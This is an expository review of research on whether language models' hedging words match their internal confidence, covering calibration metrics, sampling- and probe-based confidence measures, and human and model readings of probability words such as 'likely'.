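# Whether language models' hedging words track their internal confidence

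## What a hedge could be tracking, and how internal confidence is measured

Large language models often hedge, using words or phrases such as "probably", "I think" and "I'm not sure, but" that weaken the commitment to an answer. When a person hedges, listeners take it as a sign of how sure the speaker is. That inference is open to doubt for a language model, because it learned to hedge from human writing and from people's ratings of its replies. Its "probably" may be only a habit of style, or it may accompany uncertainty in the computation that produced the answer. To tell which, researchers need an estimate of the model's confidence that does not come from its own choice of words.

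Suppose someone asks a model when the British broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, an example question in Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. The right answer is 1998. The model replies, with no hedge, "BSkyB launched its digital service in 1998." The user then puts the same question to it twenty more times, and the answers split: eleven give 1998 and nine give 1999. Asked for a number, the model puts its confidence at 95%. (The replies and the counts here are invented.)

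This example involves four quantities with different values. The first is decisiveness, which *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024) defines as the probability that a reader would give the claim based on its wording alone. The reply sounds certain, so its decisiveness is near 100%. The second is internal confidence, which is how strongly the model itself favours an answer, whatever it writes. The repeated answers give an estimate of about 55% for 1998. The third is stated confidence, the number or label that a model gives when someone asks how sure it is, which is 95% here. The fourth is accuracy, or how often the model is right. Measuring it takes more than one question, and over a hundred questions like this one the model might get 40 right.

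The field's terms blur these distinctions. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses "linguistic confidence" for a score from 0 to 10 that the model gives on request. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (Tao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) uses "linguistic verbal uncertainty" for the hedging words in a reply, as scored by a second model. A result about requested numbers may not hold for hedges, since a model can write "95%" when asked and still put "I think" in front of the answer.

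### Calibration and faithfulness

Confidence is calibrated when it matches the actual rate of correct answers, so that about 70% of the answers given 70% confidence are right. Decisiveness, internal confidence and stated confidence can each be calibrated or miscalibrated. Faithfulness is agreement between how sure the model sounds and its internal confidence, whether or not the answer is correct.

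A model's wording can match its accuracy without matching its internal confidence, and vice versa. Suppose a model answers 100 questions on a topic where its training text was full of popular misconceptions. It gives the same answer all twenty times it is asked each question, so its internal confidence is 100%, but only 60 of its answers are right. If it puts "probably" in front of every answer, and readers take "probably" to mean 60%, its wording is perfectly calibrated but understates its internal confidence by 40 points each time. If it drops the hedge, its wording matches its internal confidence but overstates its accuracy by 40 points.

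Yona and colleagues use a case of this kind, a model that has absorbed falsehoods from conspiracy channels, to argue for faithfulness as a goal in its own right. If such a model hedged its claims according to their accuracy, its replies would misrepresent its internal state. They also argue that a model that cannot tell its right answers from its wrong ones can reach calibration only by hedging them all equally, which would not help a reader tell which answers are more likely to be right. The model can, in principle, always express its internal confidence. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, had already noted that a model could become calibrated by imitating a calibrated person without sharing that person's beliefs.

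Someone who just wants the date cares more about whether the hedging matches the odds that the answer is right. A faithful model that is sure of a falsehood states it without hedging, so its faithfulness doesn't protect that reader. Hedges that match a model's internal confidence also match its odds of being right only if that confidence is itself calibrated.

Early work compared models' expressed confidence and probabilities with whether their answers were correct. *Reducing conversational agents' overconfidence through linguistic calibration* (Mielke, Szlam and colleagues, 2020) found that the chatbot BlenderBot answered 29.45% of a set of trivia questions confidently but got only 14% of those right. A classifier using the chatbot's internal representations predicted its correctness much better than its wording did. Lin and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-3 to state reasonably calibrated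 confidence in its arithmetic. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) showed that Anthropic's largest models of the time, with up to 52 billion parameters, gave well-calibrated probabilities on multiple-choice questions.

### Two scores for a confidence measure

Suppose a model gives ten answers, six right and four wrong. It assigns confidence 0.9 to five of them, four of which are right, and 0.5 to the other five, two of which are right.

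The expected calibration error (ECE) sorts answers into bins of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin $B_m$ by its share of the $n$ answers:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here the gaps are |0.8 − 0.9| and |0.4 − 0.5|, so the ECE is 0.1. Zero is best.

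AUROC, short for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. For example, six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. If the right answer's confidence is higher in 12 pairs, lower in 2, and the same in 10, the AUROC is (12 + 5)/24, or about 0.71. Guessing would give 0.5, and a score of 1 means every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one.

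The same ten answers under other confidence values show how little the two scores have to do with each other:

| Confidence in the five answers with 4 right | Confidence in the five answers with 2 right | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.71 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.37 | 0.71 |

A model that is right 60% of the time and gives every answer a confidence of 0.6 has a perfect ECE, but its scores cannot separate right answers from wrong ones. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) found a similar pattern in five small models from the open Qwen2.5 family, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. On 842 questions, stated confidence had a lower ECE (0.037) than agreement among repeated answers (0.070). But stated confidence stayed close to the average success rate of 28%,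 even after recalibration. Agreement among repeated answers had twice its resolution, the component of a forecast score that rewards telling right from wrong. ECE also depends on the number of bins. Using 10 bins instead of 15 cut the ECE of a third signal, read from the network's internals, from 0.050 to 0.034 on the same data. A low ECE without an AUROC or a plot beside it is therefore weak evidence that a confidence measure is informative about individual answers.

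### Tokens, activations and two kinds of model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a vector of numbers for each token in its input and revises that vector layer by layer, through 28 layers in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. These vectors are the model's activations. The model uses the last token's vector from the final layer to compute a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one. The program picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process. A setting called temperature adjusts how the program picks. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and lower values favour the most likely tokens.

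A base model is trained only to predict the next token of a huge body of text. The penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) explains why this should produce calibration as a by-product. If a model puts 70% on its top answer to certain questions but is right on only 60% of them, shifting some probability away from that answer would lower the penalty. Training should make such an easy improvement, provided the model can estimate, before it writes anything, how likely it is to end up giving each answer.

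Instruction-tuned models, the kind people chat with, are trained further to follow requests, often using human preference ratings. Training on these ratings favours replies that people like, whether or not the model's probabilities match how often it is right. In more than 650 evaluations on trivia and mathematics, Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models answering directly were nearly always well calibrated, even at a billion parameters or fewer, while instruction-tuned models were often overconfident. Among three models built on the same Mistral base, the one with preference training was clearly miscalibrated, while the one trained further only to imitate example conversations was closer to the base model's calibration.

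Post-training does not always harm calibration, and the harm is sometimes easy to correct. Kadavath and colleagues found that models trained on preferences looked miscalibrated, but a simple change of temperature made them fairly well calibrated on several tests. In those cases, the training had mostly pushed the probabilities toward 0 and 1 without changing their order. Tao and colleagues found that the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3 models did better than the base versions, with lower ECE and higher AUROC. This conflicts less directly with the results of Nakkiran and colleagues than it seems, because Tao and colleagues averaged token probabilities over whole replies, whereas Nakkiran and colleagues counted repeated answers. Still, we can't assume that a chatbot's internal confidence is a good guide to the truth.

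### Reading confidence from token probabilities

The simplest case is a multiple-choice question on which the model must answer with a letter. Researchers take the logits $z$ of the option letters and apply the softmax to those alone:

$$\mathrm{conf}(a)=\frac{e^{z_a}}{\sum_{k\in\text{options}}e^{z_k}}$$

If the model gives A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.48, 0.12, 0.12 and 0.08, the remaining 0.20 is on other tokens. Normalising over the four options excludes that 0.20 and gives a confidence in A of 0.48/0.80, or 0.60.

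The probability a model gives an answer option depends on the question's format. Kadavath and colleagues found good calibration when the model saw lettered options before choosing, but noticeably worse calibration when they replaced one option with "none of the above". Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, found that many instruction-tuned models put nearly all the probability on one letter whatever the question, though Mistral's instruction-tuned models were an exception. Among models that write out their reasoning first, OpenAI's gpt-oss and Mistral's Magistral settle on an option early and also put nearly all the probability on one letter, while DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 compare several options and spread the probability among them. A probability taken after the reasoning measures confidence in a letter given everything the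 model has just written, so it may be far higher than the model's confidence before it began reasoning. Zhang and colleagues, who use option probabilities as their internal measure for classification tasks, warn against treating them as the model's true uncertainty.

A related measure, P(True), works for answers of any form. Researchers show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true or false, and record the probability of the token for "true". This measure falls somewhere between internal and stated confidence, because the model is explicitly asked to judge its answer, but the number comes from the token probabilities rather than the text.

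For an answer in free text there is no list of options to normalise over. The probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, which shrinks as the answer gets longer, so researchers usually average the logarithms over the $N$ tokens:

$$\bar\ell(s)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(s_i\mid s_{<i},x)$$

where $x$ is the question and $s_{<i}$ stands for the tokens already written. Raising $e$ to the power $\bar\ell$ turns the average back into a number between 0 and 1.

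Suppose the reply about BSkyB is five tokens long. The first four have probabilities 0.90, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.95, and the last, the year, has 0.55. The product of these probabilities, 0.40, understates the model's confidence in the year because it also includes uncertainty about phrasing. The length-normalised value, 0.83, overstates that confidence because it averages in the four high-probability tokens. Farquhar and colleagues concede that length normalisation has some empirical success but "little theoretical justification", and the review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) still considers the resulting measure biased by length.

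Length is not the only way that phrasing affects probability. A model spreads probability over the different ways of stating a claim, so a claim with many paraphrases may have a low probability in each. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) gives the example of a model that splits its probability between "France's capital is Paris" and "Paris is France's capital". The model's uncertainty here is only about wording, which doesn't matter to a reader.

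### Counting repeated answers

Sampling gets round the wording by asking the question again and again and comparing what the answers mean. Suppose the twenty answers about BSkyB took these forms:

| Answer | Times |
|---|---|
| "1998" | 4 |
| "It launched in 1998" | 3 |
| "1 October 1998" | 4 |
| "1999" | 5 |
| "In 1999" | 4 |

Sampling consistency is the share of repeated answers $A_1,\dots,A_k$ that do not contradict the given answer $A$:

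$$\mathrm{conf}(A)=1-\frac{m}{k}$$

Here $m$ is the number of repeated answers that contradict $A$. For "1998", nine of the twenty samples contradict it, so its confidence is 1 − 9/20 = 0.55. For "1999" it would be 0.45. Yona and colleagues use this measure with twenty samples and have a second language model judge whether each sample contradicts the answer. On 100 examples, the resulting scores correlated at 0.97 with scores from the researchers' own labels. With only twenty samples, a value of 0.55 has a standard error of about 0.11, so small differences between individual questions mean little. Vague answers also score high, since hardly any sample would contradict "in the late 1990s".

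Semantic entropy describes the spread of all the answers at once. Software groups the samples into clusters with the same meaning, and the entropy is

$$\mathrm{SE}=-\sum_{c}p(c)\log p(c)$$

where $p(c)$ is the share of samples in cluster $c$. It is zero when every answer means the same and grows as they scatter. If all the 1998 answers form one cluster, the shares are 0.55 and 0.45 and the entropy, with natural logarithms, is 0.69, almost the maximum for two meanings. Treating the five wordings in the table as five different answers would give 1.60, most of which is variety of phrasing.

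The result therefore depends on how the answers are grouped. Kuhn and colleagues, who introduced semantic entropy, put two answers in one cluster only if each entails the other. "1 October 1998" entails "1998", but "1998" does not entail the full date. Applied strictly, the rule splits the samples into clusters of seven, four and nine, the entropy rises to 1.05, and 1999 becomes the most common answer. Farquhar and colleagues had this problem with the real BSkyB question. Llama 2 Chat 70B sometimes gave the year and sometimes the full date, and their method flagged the model as uncertain. To avoid this problem, Yona and colleagues count contradictions instead, because a model that alternates between "Hawaii" and "Honolulu, Hawaii" as Barack Obama's birthplace is not uncertain about where he was born.

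Researchers can estimate $p(c)$ in several ways. One is to use the share of samples that fall in the cluster, which requires no access to probabilities and so works on closed models. Where token probabilities are available, researchers can instead add up the probabilities of the answers in each cluster. The 2023 and 2024 papers combine these sums differently, so their entropy values are not interchangeable.

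Semantic entropy is good at detecting wrong answers. Across 30 combinations of tasks and instruction-tuned models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, Farquhar and colleagues measured an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy that ignores meaning and 0.698 for P(True). It is less suited to judging hedges because, as Tao and colleagues point out, it gives one score for the question rather than a score for each answer. The entropy of 0.69 is the same whether the model replies 1998 or 1999, but a hedge applies to one particular claim. Semantic entropy is also not a probability, so it can show whether hedging rises with uncertainty but not whether a given "probably" is too strong. Sampling consistency has neither problem, so it is the more natural measure to compare hedges against.

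Counting samples cannot catch an error that the model makes every time. If all twenty answers were 1999, consistency would be 1 and semantic entropy 0. Farquhar and colleagues exclude such cases, limiting their claims to answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) suggests that average token probability might help there, since a model could in principle repeat an answer while giving its tokens low probability. Missing a repeated error is not a flaw when the measure is used to assess faithfulness, because the model does favour the wrong answer.

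Agreement among a model's answers is a popular measure of confidence, but studies disagree on whether it is calibrated. Müller and colleagues tested four measures on 685,000 long answers to scientific and mathematical questions from instruction-tuned and reasoning models, and only agreement among final answers was well calibrated. Nakkiran and colleagues found poor calibration in very similar conditions, both in instruction-tuned models and in base models that reason before answering. On school arithmetic, the reasoning base models were underconfident, because their most common answer was almost always right but made up only a weak plurality of the 50 samples. Part of the difference between the studies may come from how they measured agreement. On multiple-choice questions, Müller and colleagues had the model judge each option separately as right or wrong and measured agreement on those judgements,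 while Nakkiran and colleagues used the share of samples that gave the most common free-form answer.

### Probes

Ten or twenty runs for every question are expensive. A probe needs one. It is a simple model, usually linear, that researchers train to predict some property from a network's activations:

$$\hat p=\sigma(w\cdot h+b)$$

Here $h$ is the activation vector at a chosen layer and token, the vector $w$ and the number $b$ are fitted on examples, and $\sigma$ maps the result into the range from 0 to 1. $w$ is a direction in activation space, and the further $h$ lies along it, the higher the prediction.

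Ghosh and colleagues, for example, recorded the activations at the last token of each question's prompt, before the model had written anything, and sampled ten answers per question. They labelled a question "inconsistent" if its semantic entropy was above the median for that model and task, then fitted a probe at each of 21 depths to predict the label. An early version of their code kept recording while the model answered, which would have given the probe information from the answer itself. They fixed this and added a test for it.

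What a probe measures depends on the labels it is trained on. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) trains on semantic entropy, as Ghosh and colleagues do, so its probes estimate how much the model's answers would vary in meaning. *LProp* (2026) trains its probe on whether answers were wrong, so the probe predicts accuracy, and that prediction can be low even for a claim the model makes consistently. Comparing hedges with this kind of probe is therefore closer to a test of calibration than of faithfulness.

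A probe may also succeed by detecting something other than the model's confidence. Kadavath and colleagues, who trained models to predict whether they would get a question right, worried that the predictor might be learning how hard questions are in general. They compared two models of similar ability with different training data and found that each was slightly better at predicting its own successes than the other's. Ghosh and colleagues ran a stricter check, comparing their probe with a classifier that used only the words of the question. In nine of eleven settings with factual questions, the classifier did at least as well as the probe at the earliest layer where the probe worked. For the instruction-tuned 7-billion-parameter model on questions about well-known subjects, the word classifier had an AUROC of 0.84 and the early probe 0.80. Probes at deeper layers reached 0.88, though choosing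 the best of 21 depths inflates that figure. Probes also generalize poorly. A similar classifier in the study by Farquhar and colleagues got worse when the test questions came from a different dataset than its training questions.

Even a probe that passes all these checks shows only that the information is present in the activations. The model may never use it to generate text. Researchers test this by adding the probe's direction to the activations while the model runs, a technique called steering, and checking whether the output changes.

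## How people and models turn probability words into numbers

Whether "probably" overstates a model's confidence depends on the number readers attach to it. Intelligence agencies faced this question decades before language models existed.

In March 1951, a US intelligence estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". In *Words of Estimative Probability*, a 1964 article for fellow CIA analysts, Sherman Kent recalls a State Department official asking what odds the phrase stood for. Kent had meant about 65%, but the official had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other members of the board that had agreed on the wording, and their figures ranged from 20% to 80%.

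Kent and a colleague responded with a chart that tied five phrases to ranges, such as 75%, give or take 12 percentage points, for "probable". They set the figures by judgement, without surveying readers. They gave "possible" no figure because they reserved it for events whose odds nobody could estimate, and they ruled out modifying it with words such as "serious". Kent eventually gave up on getting the agency to adopt the chart. Some colleagues thought it gave language a false precision, and writers kept adding synonyms, so that "we believe" came to mean "probable" and "we doubt" came to mean "probably not".

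Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* reports a survey from the same period of 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers. He counted a consensus when at least 70% of answers fell within 10 points of the most common one. "Probably" met that standard, with 90% of analysts within 10 points of 75%, and so did "likely", with 83% of them close to 70%. "Possibly" fell short at 53%, as did "believe" at 55%. Hedges like "I think" may have the same problem as "believe", since they show whose view it is but not how likely it is to be right.

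Two more recent surveys cover a similar vocabulary. The University of Illinois' *Perception of Probability Words* gives the answers of 123 people, mostly undergraduates, from 2019. Kucharski, in *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*, describes an online quiz with more than 5,000 participants, and Thimons (2026), in *Tidy Tuesday*, worked out the spread of its answers. All figures here are percentages:

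| Phrase | Kent's chart | University of Illinois: median (middle half) | Thimons: median (middle 80%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93 ± 6 | 95 (90–98) | 95 (90–99) |
| Highly likely | 93 ± 6 | 90 (80–95) | 90 (75–95) |
| Likely | 75 ± 12 | 70 (65–75) | 75 (60–85) |
| Probable | 75 ± 12 | 70 (60–75) | 75 (60–85) |
| Realistic possibility | – | – | 60 (25–80) |
| About even | 50 ± 10 | 50 (50–50) | 50 (50–50) |
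| Might happen | – | – | 40 (15–60) |
| Unlikely | 30 ± 10 | 20 (10–30) | 20 (5–30) |
| Improbable | 30 ± 10 | 10 (5–22.5) | 10 (1–30) |

The two surveys' medians agree well, though neither sample represents the general public. Readers put "unlikely" and "improbable" 10 to 20 points lower than Kent did. Publishing an official scale doesn't seem to help much. According to the Illinois page, 23 NATO officers in one study knew Kent's scale but did not follow it. Britain's official scale defines "realistic possibility" as 40–50%, but the quiz participants' median was 60%, and the phrase had the widest spread of the 19 tested.

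### A word as a distribution

One number is enough for "about even", where nearly everyone gives the same answer, but not for most hedges. If a model with an internal confidence of 60% writes "likely", the hedge overstates its confidence by 15 points when measured against the quiz median of 75%. But at least a tenth of the participants read "likely" as 60% or less, and for them the hedge doesn't overstate the model's confidence. Another tenth read it as 85% or more, so for them the gap is at least 25 points.

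Researchers therefore record the share of readers $P(k\mid u)$ who give each number $k$ for a phrase $u$. The decisiveness of the phrase is the average over readers:

$$d(u)=\sum_k k\,P(k\mid u)$$

The average number for a phrase can be one that few readers would give. Wark found two separate peaks in the analysts' answers for "serious possibility", which is how a board could approve the phrase without agreeing on what it meant. Small differences between averages also mean little. About 86% of the answers in the Illinois survey ended in 0 or 5, and Kucharski found that some people's ranking of two phrases contradicted their own numbers.

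### How models read the same words

Early language models performed near chance at matching probability words to likelihoods. Sileo and Moens (2022), in *Probing neural language models for understanding of words of estimative probability*, tested versions of GPT-2 and RoBERTa with under 130 million parameters. Each test item paired a premise with a conclusion whose likelihood people had already rated. The model had to choose between a sentence with a fitting probability word and one whose word was at least 40 points off. GPT-2 got 45.6% right and RoBERTa 53.2%, compared with 50% for guessing and an average of 89.5% for two human annotators. Fine-tuning on such items raised RoBERTa's score to 84.4%.

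Chat models came much closer to human readings without special training. Tang, Shen and Kejriwal (2024), in *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, put each of the 17 phrases from the Illinois survey into 15 short sentences. For example, they gave the model "They will probably launch before us" and asked how likely it thought the other side was to launch first. GPT-4's median matched the human median for "almost certain", "highly likely" and "about even". It was off by 15 points for "likely" and by 10 for "probable", "unlikely", "we doubt" and "little chance". GPT-4's answers differed significantly from people's on 12 of the 17 phrases, and GPT-3.5's on 11. Two small Llama 2 models were often further off.

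Translating the prompts into Chinese moved GPT-4's median estimate by 10 points for "highly likely" and by 40 for "we doubt", which moved by 65 in GPT-3.5. Baidu's ERNIE-4, which was trained mainly on Chinese text, also differed from the English-language survey by 40 points on "we doubt", so the Chinese translation may not mean the same thing as the English. Swapping "he" for "she" made almost no difference. For a few low-probability phrases, sentences about "he" gave slightly different estimates from gender-neutral ones, by 4 or 5 points in GPT-3.5. But the "he" sentences were all about personal habits, such as taking the bus to work, so gender may not be the cause.

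An answer of 80% to Tang and colleagues' question might reflect the meaning of "probably" or the model's own estimate of who tends to launch first. Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, separated the two by attributing the hedge to somebody else. They used sentences such as "Maria believes it is likely that her boss has two pets" and asked how likely Maria thinks it is. They wrote 60 statements that no reader could check and combined them with 14 expressions. Each of 94 people in the United States judged 28 sentences, answering in steps of five from 0 to 100, which gave 188 human answers per expression.

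Ten models then answered the same questions. The main score, proportional agreement, is the percentage of human answers that match the model's answer exactly, averaged over sentences and expressions. If a model answers 80 for "likely" and a quarter of the human answers were 80, that reply scores 25. A model that always gave the most common human answer would score 27.6, the maximum.

| Who answered | Statements nobody could check | Easy trivia statements |
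|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 25.4 | 21.3 |
| GPT-4 | 24.4 | 22.1 |
| Llama 3 70B | 23.6 | 18.9 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 21.8 | 18.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 21.8 | 15.2 |
| ChatGPT | 19.7 | 15.3 |
| GPT-4o | 18.9 | 15.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 17.8 | 10.1 |
| Individual people, on average | 17.6 | 16.7 |
| OLMo 7B | 11.1 | 7.6 |
| Gemma 2B | 8.1 | 5.3 |

On the statements nobody could check, seven of the ten models scored significantly higher than individual people did on average. Answers closer to the most common one score higher, and the models' answers cluster much more tightly than people's, so this result does not show that the models understand hedges better than people do.

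Averaged over the 14 expressions, GPT-4's mean answer was 4.6 points from the human mean, compared with 8.9 points for individual people. This is compatible with Tang and colleagues' finding that GPT-4 differed from people on most phrases. A statistical test can detect a steady offset of 10 points, even though two people can easily differ by that much over the same word.

### When the model has its own view of the claim

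The last column of the table comes from a second set of 60 statements, which Belem and colleagues built from easy trivia questions. Half were true (for example, that the capital of Peru is Lima) and half were false. The question was still how likely the speaker thinks the statement is, so whether it was true should not have affected the answers.

The models' scores fell by 4.3 points on average and people's by 0.9, and only four models still beat the human average. The six best models gave the same expression a number 7.0 points lower, on average, when the statement was false than when it was true. This gap varied widely by word, reaching 49.5 points for "possible" but staying near 6 for "uncertain" in most models. On 400 further statements from school science, every model except Gemma 2B showed a gap, from 5.9 points in OLMo 7B to 17.3 in Llama 3 70B.

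When a hedged statement was false, the models adjusted their numbers much more than the people in the study did, though both had the same information. A small adjustment would be sensible, since someone who hedges a falsehood probably has real doubts about it.

The effect can also show up in what models write. Belem and colleagues gave ChatGPT two passages with the same structure, both reporting that scientists found something "probable". Its headline for the claim that human activity drives climate change used "Conclude", while its headline for the claim that early vaccination raises the risk of autism used "Suggests Possible Link". Readers can't tell from the second headline how sure the scientists were, though softening a false claim may be good for them.

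This is also a problem for research on hedging, because researchers often use a second model to score how confident a reply sounds, as Tao and colleagues did. If the scoring model can identify an answer as wrong, it may score the hedge in front of it as less confident than a person would. Hedges would then appear to track accuracy better than they do.

### The words without a speaker or a statement

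In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (August 2026), Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic tested probability words without a speaker or a statement. They gave 11 words, one at a time, to 19 models, from Mistral 7B to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and asked for the probability, from 0 to 100, that "the event described by the word" would happen. Each model answered ten times per word. They compared the answers with an older synthesis of 20 human studies.

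On average, the models put the words in the same order as people and agreed almost perfectly with them on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". The models' readings of the other words were generally higher than people's. They differed most on "possible", which averaged about 51 for the models and 37 for people. The human average is a poor summary, because people split between readings near zero and near 50.

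The upward shift can't come from the model's opinion of a claim, because there was no claim to judge. Belem and colleagues had found a distortion that depends on the statement, whereas the one Petridis and colleagues found comes from the words themselves and would remain even if a model ignored its own beliefs. Petridis and colleagues also suspected that the shift is larger for negative words such as "unlikely", but the difference was only about 2 points and the evidence for it was borderline.

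They also compared opposites. If "likely" and "unlikely" were exact complements, their average readings $\mu$ would add up to 100, so this gap would be zero:

$$D=\mu(\text{likely})+\mu(\text{unlikely})-100$$

$D$ was −15 for people in the older studies and −4.3 for the models. For "probable" and "improbable", it was −16 for people and −8.75 for the models. So the models treat opposites more symmetrically than people do.

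Some of the difference may come from the age of the human data, as Petridis and colleagues acknowledge. In the 2026 quiz, Thimons reports averages of 72.6 for "likely" and 19.0 for "unlikely", which makes $D$ −8.4, much closer to the models. But for "probable" and "improbable", $D$ is −15.2, almost the same as in the older studies.

Asking the models to explain their answers made most of them more consistent but did not remove the upward shift. It also caused errors in some models. GPT-5.4 nano, for example, sometimes produced explanations that put "impossible" at 50% or even 90%.

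All these studies ask for a number directly, but Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs*, inferred it from choices. Seven models chose between two lotteries with the same prize, one with its chance of winning given as a number and the other with its chance given as a word. A word's implied value for a model is the numerical chance at which the model picked each lottery equally often. The models ranked the words similarly, but the implied values differed between models. When the researchers replaced the numbers in other lotteries with words of similar implied value, the models' choices changed, including how much weight they gave to losses. The replacements were approximate because the researchers rescaled the values of paired words to add up to 100%, which could account for part of the change.

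### Choosing a word for a given probability

A model that hedges has to go the other way, from a likelihood to a word. Tang and colleagues tested this by giving GPT-4 samples of past measurements. One item listed 20 heights, 12 of them below 99, and GPT-4 had to choose whether the next would be "almost certainly", "likely", "maybe", "unlikely" or "almost certainly not" below 99. GPT-4 beat chance on all four of their consistency scores but was well short of perfect on most. It was nearly perfect on the score that checks whether the words stay in order as the probability rises, but only because it kept choosing the same word, which can't be out of order.

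Newer models can do much better. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, showed nine models lists of 100 simulated risk estimates and had them pick one of seven words, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". Their calibration score, from 0 to 1, measures whether stronger words go with higher probabilities, and is lower if a model never uses some of the words. GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 and picked the same word every time for the same input. Qwen3-32B scored 0.78, and most of the smaller models did much worse. GPT-5.4 was off by 8 percentage points on average when compared with ranges set by experts, while most of the other models were off by 24 to 41.

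The same models also had to describe how uncertain each set of estimates was, from "completely certain" to "completely uncertain". This differs from likelihood, since one can be quite sure that the chance of a flood is 50%. No model scored above 0.40, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.37, because they kept to mild phrases such as "somewhat certain". The test may penalise good judgement when a model never says "completely uncertain", since even the widest simulated distribution has a standard deviation of only about 7 percentage points. GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57 when the researchers used the variance of the estimates as the benchmark instead.

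Petridis and colleagues tested whether a model is consistent when it converts numbers to words and back. They gave it a random number from 0 to 100, asked for a matching word, and then asked in a fresh query what number that word stands for. If 63 becomes "likely" and "likely" becomes 70, the error is 7. Some error is unavoidable because a model has a limited number of words to choose from. If those words stand for $k$ evenly spaced values, the average error can't go below $25/k$. A model that always answered 50 would have an average error of 25.

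| Model | Average round-trip error |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 12.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.0 |
| Qwen 14B | 26.3 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 26.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 27.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 27.7 |

The large models are close to consistent. The bottom four did worse than a model that ignored the question, and Mistral 7B's results were statistically indistinguishable from chance. But when Belem and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B full sentences about a speaker, it matched human readings about as well as a typical person. It may have difficulty choosing the word, or interpreting a word without context. In either case, a hedge from a small open model is an unreliable guide to any particular number.

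The two directions agree less well across studies. A consistent model that reads "likely" as a higher probability than people do should pick a weaker word than people would for a given probability. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues found that all nine of their models instead tended to overstate the likelihood, though GPT-5.4 did so by only a point. Their models and human scale differed from those of Petridis and colleagues, which may explain the conflict.

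In all these experiments, the likelihood came from the prompt, as a number, a set of data or another speaker's word. To report its own confidence, a model must not only understand "likely" but also estimate how sure it is of its answer, and that estimate has to affect which word it writes. GPT-5.4 might choose the right word for every probability it is shown and still put "likely" in front of an answer it would give every time. Petridis and colleagues warn that people will underestimate the probability a model assigns when it writes "unlikely", but that follows only if the model chose the word to match a probability.

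### What users infer

Users can't see a model's probabilities, so they judge its confidence by its wording. Belem and colleagues cite several studies, including one by Steyvers and colleagues, in which people changed their estimate of whether a model was right when its answers contained hedges. According to Petridis and colleagues, Steyvers and colleagues (2025) also found that people systematically overestimate how accurate model answers are, and that longer explanations make an answer seem more confident whether or not it is more accurate. Someone who reads "probably" followed by four paragraphs of explanation may therefore be more confident in the answer than the 70% that survey respondents assign to the word.

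## Do the hedges models write match their internal confidence?

Comparing a hedge with internal confidence requires putting both on the same scale. Yona and colleagues did this in 2024 with a score that later studies have adopted. They split a response $R$ into its claims $A_1,\dots,A_n$, take the gap between decisiveness and internal confidence for each one, and subtract the average gap from 1:

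$$F(R)=1-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl|\mathrm{dec}(A_i)-\mathrm{conf}(A_i)\bigr|$$

A score of 1 means the wording matches the model's confidence in every claim. Hedging too much and hedging too little lower the score equally.

In the BSkyB example, the model's repeated answers put its confidence in the 1998 date at 0.55. Its unhedged reply has a decisiveness of about 1, so the gap is 0.45 and the score is 0.55. If the model had written "BSkyB probably launched its digital service in 1998", readers would put the claim at about 0.70, and the score would be 0.85. Adding to this hedged reply an unhedged claim that the model never contradicts, such as "BSkyB was a British broadcaster", would raise the score to 0.925, because the second claim has no gap.

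Internal confidence here means how consistent a model's answers are when it is asked the same question 20 times. A judge model, Google's Gemini Ultra in the 2024 study, checks those answers for contradictions and also rates how decisive a reply sounds. For the rating, it receives the question, the reply and a few worked examples, then extracts the claim and scores the decisiveness of its wording from 0 to 1.

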